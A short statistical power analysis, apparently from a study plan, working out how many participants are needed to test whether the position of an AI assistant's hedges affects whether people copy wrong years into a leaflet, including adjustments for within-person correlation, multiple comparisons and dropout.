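Suppose 60% of the wrong years end up in the leaflet with one position and 55% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs this many decisions about wrong years for each position:

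(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

This treats every decision as independent, as if each came from a different person. In fact, each person makes ten of them, and a cautious person will tend to be cautious every time. If any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number must grow by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes about 4,284 decisions, or 429 people per position and 2,145 across the five groups. Comparing all four hedge positions with one another takes six comparisons, and a simple correction for making that many raises the requirement to about 662 people per group, or 3,310 in total.

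The correlation is a guess. At 0.1, the uncorrected requirement falls to about 291 people per group, and at 0.4 it rises to about 704, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation first. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is the same for every pair of answers and in every group, and that the effect of position doesn't vary much from question to question. The analysis should allow for differences between questions as well as between people. If a quarter of participants don't return for the memory test, the researchers would need 572 per group at the start to keep 429.

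Showing every position to every participant would require fewer participants, because each person would serve as their own comparison. About 640 people would be enough before correcting for multiple comparisons, given two wrong years per position, the same correlation, and effects of position that vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. But this design also assumes that seeing a hedge in one position doesn't change how people respond to the next one, which is doubtful because someone who has just found a warning at the end of one answer may read to the end of the next. The larger experiment avoids this problem and is closer to ordinary use, where an assistant may keep its hedges in the same place.
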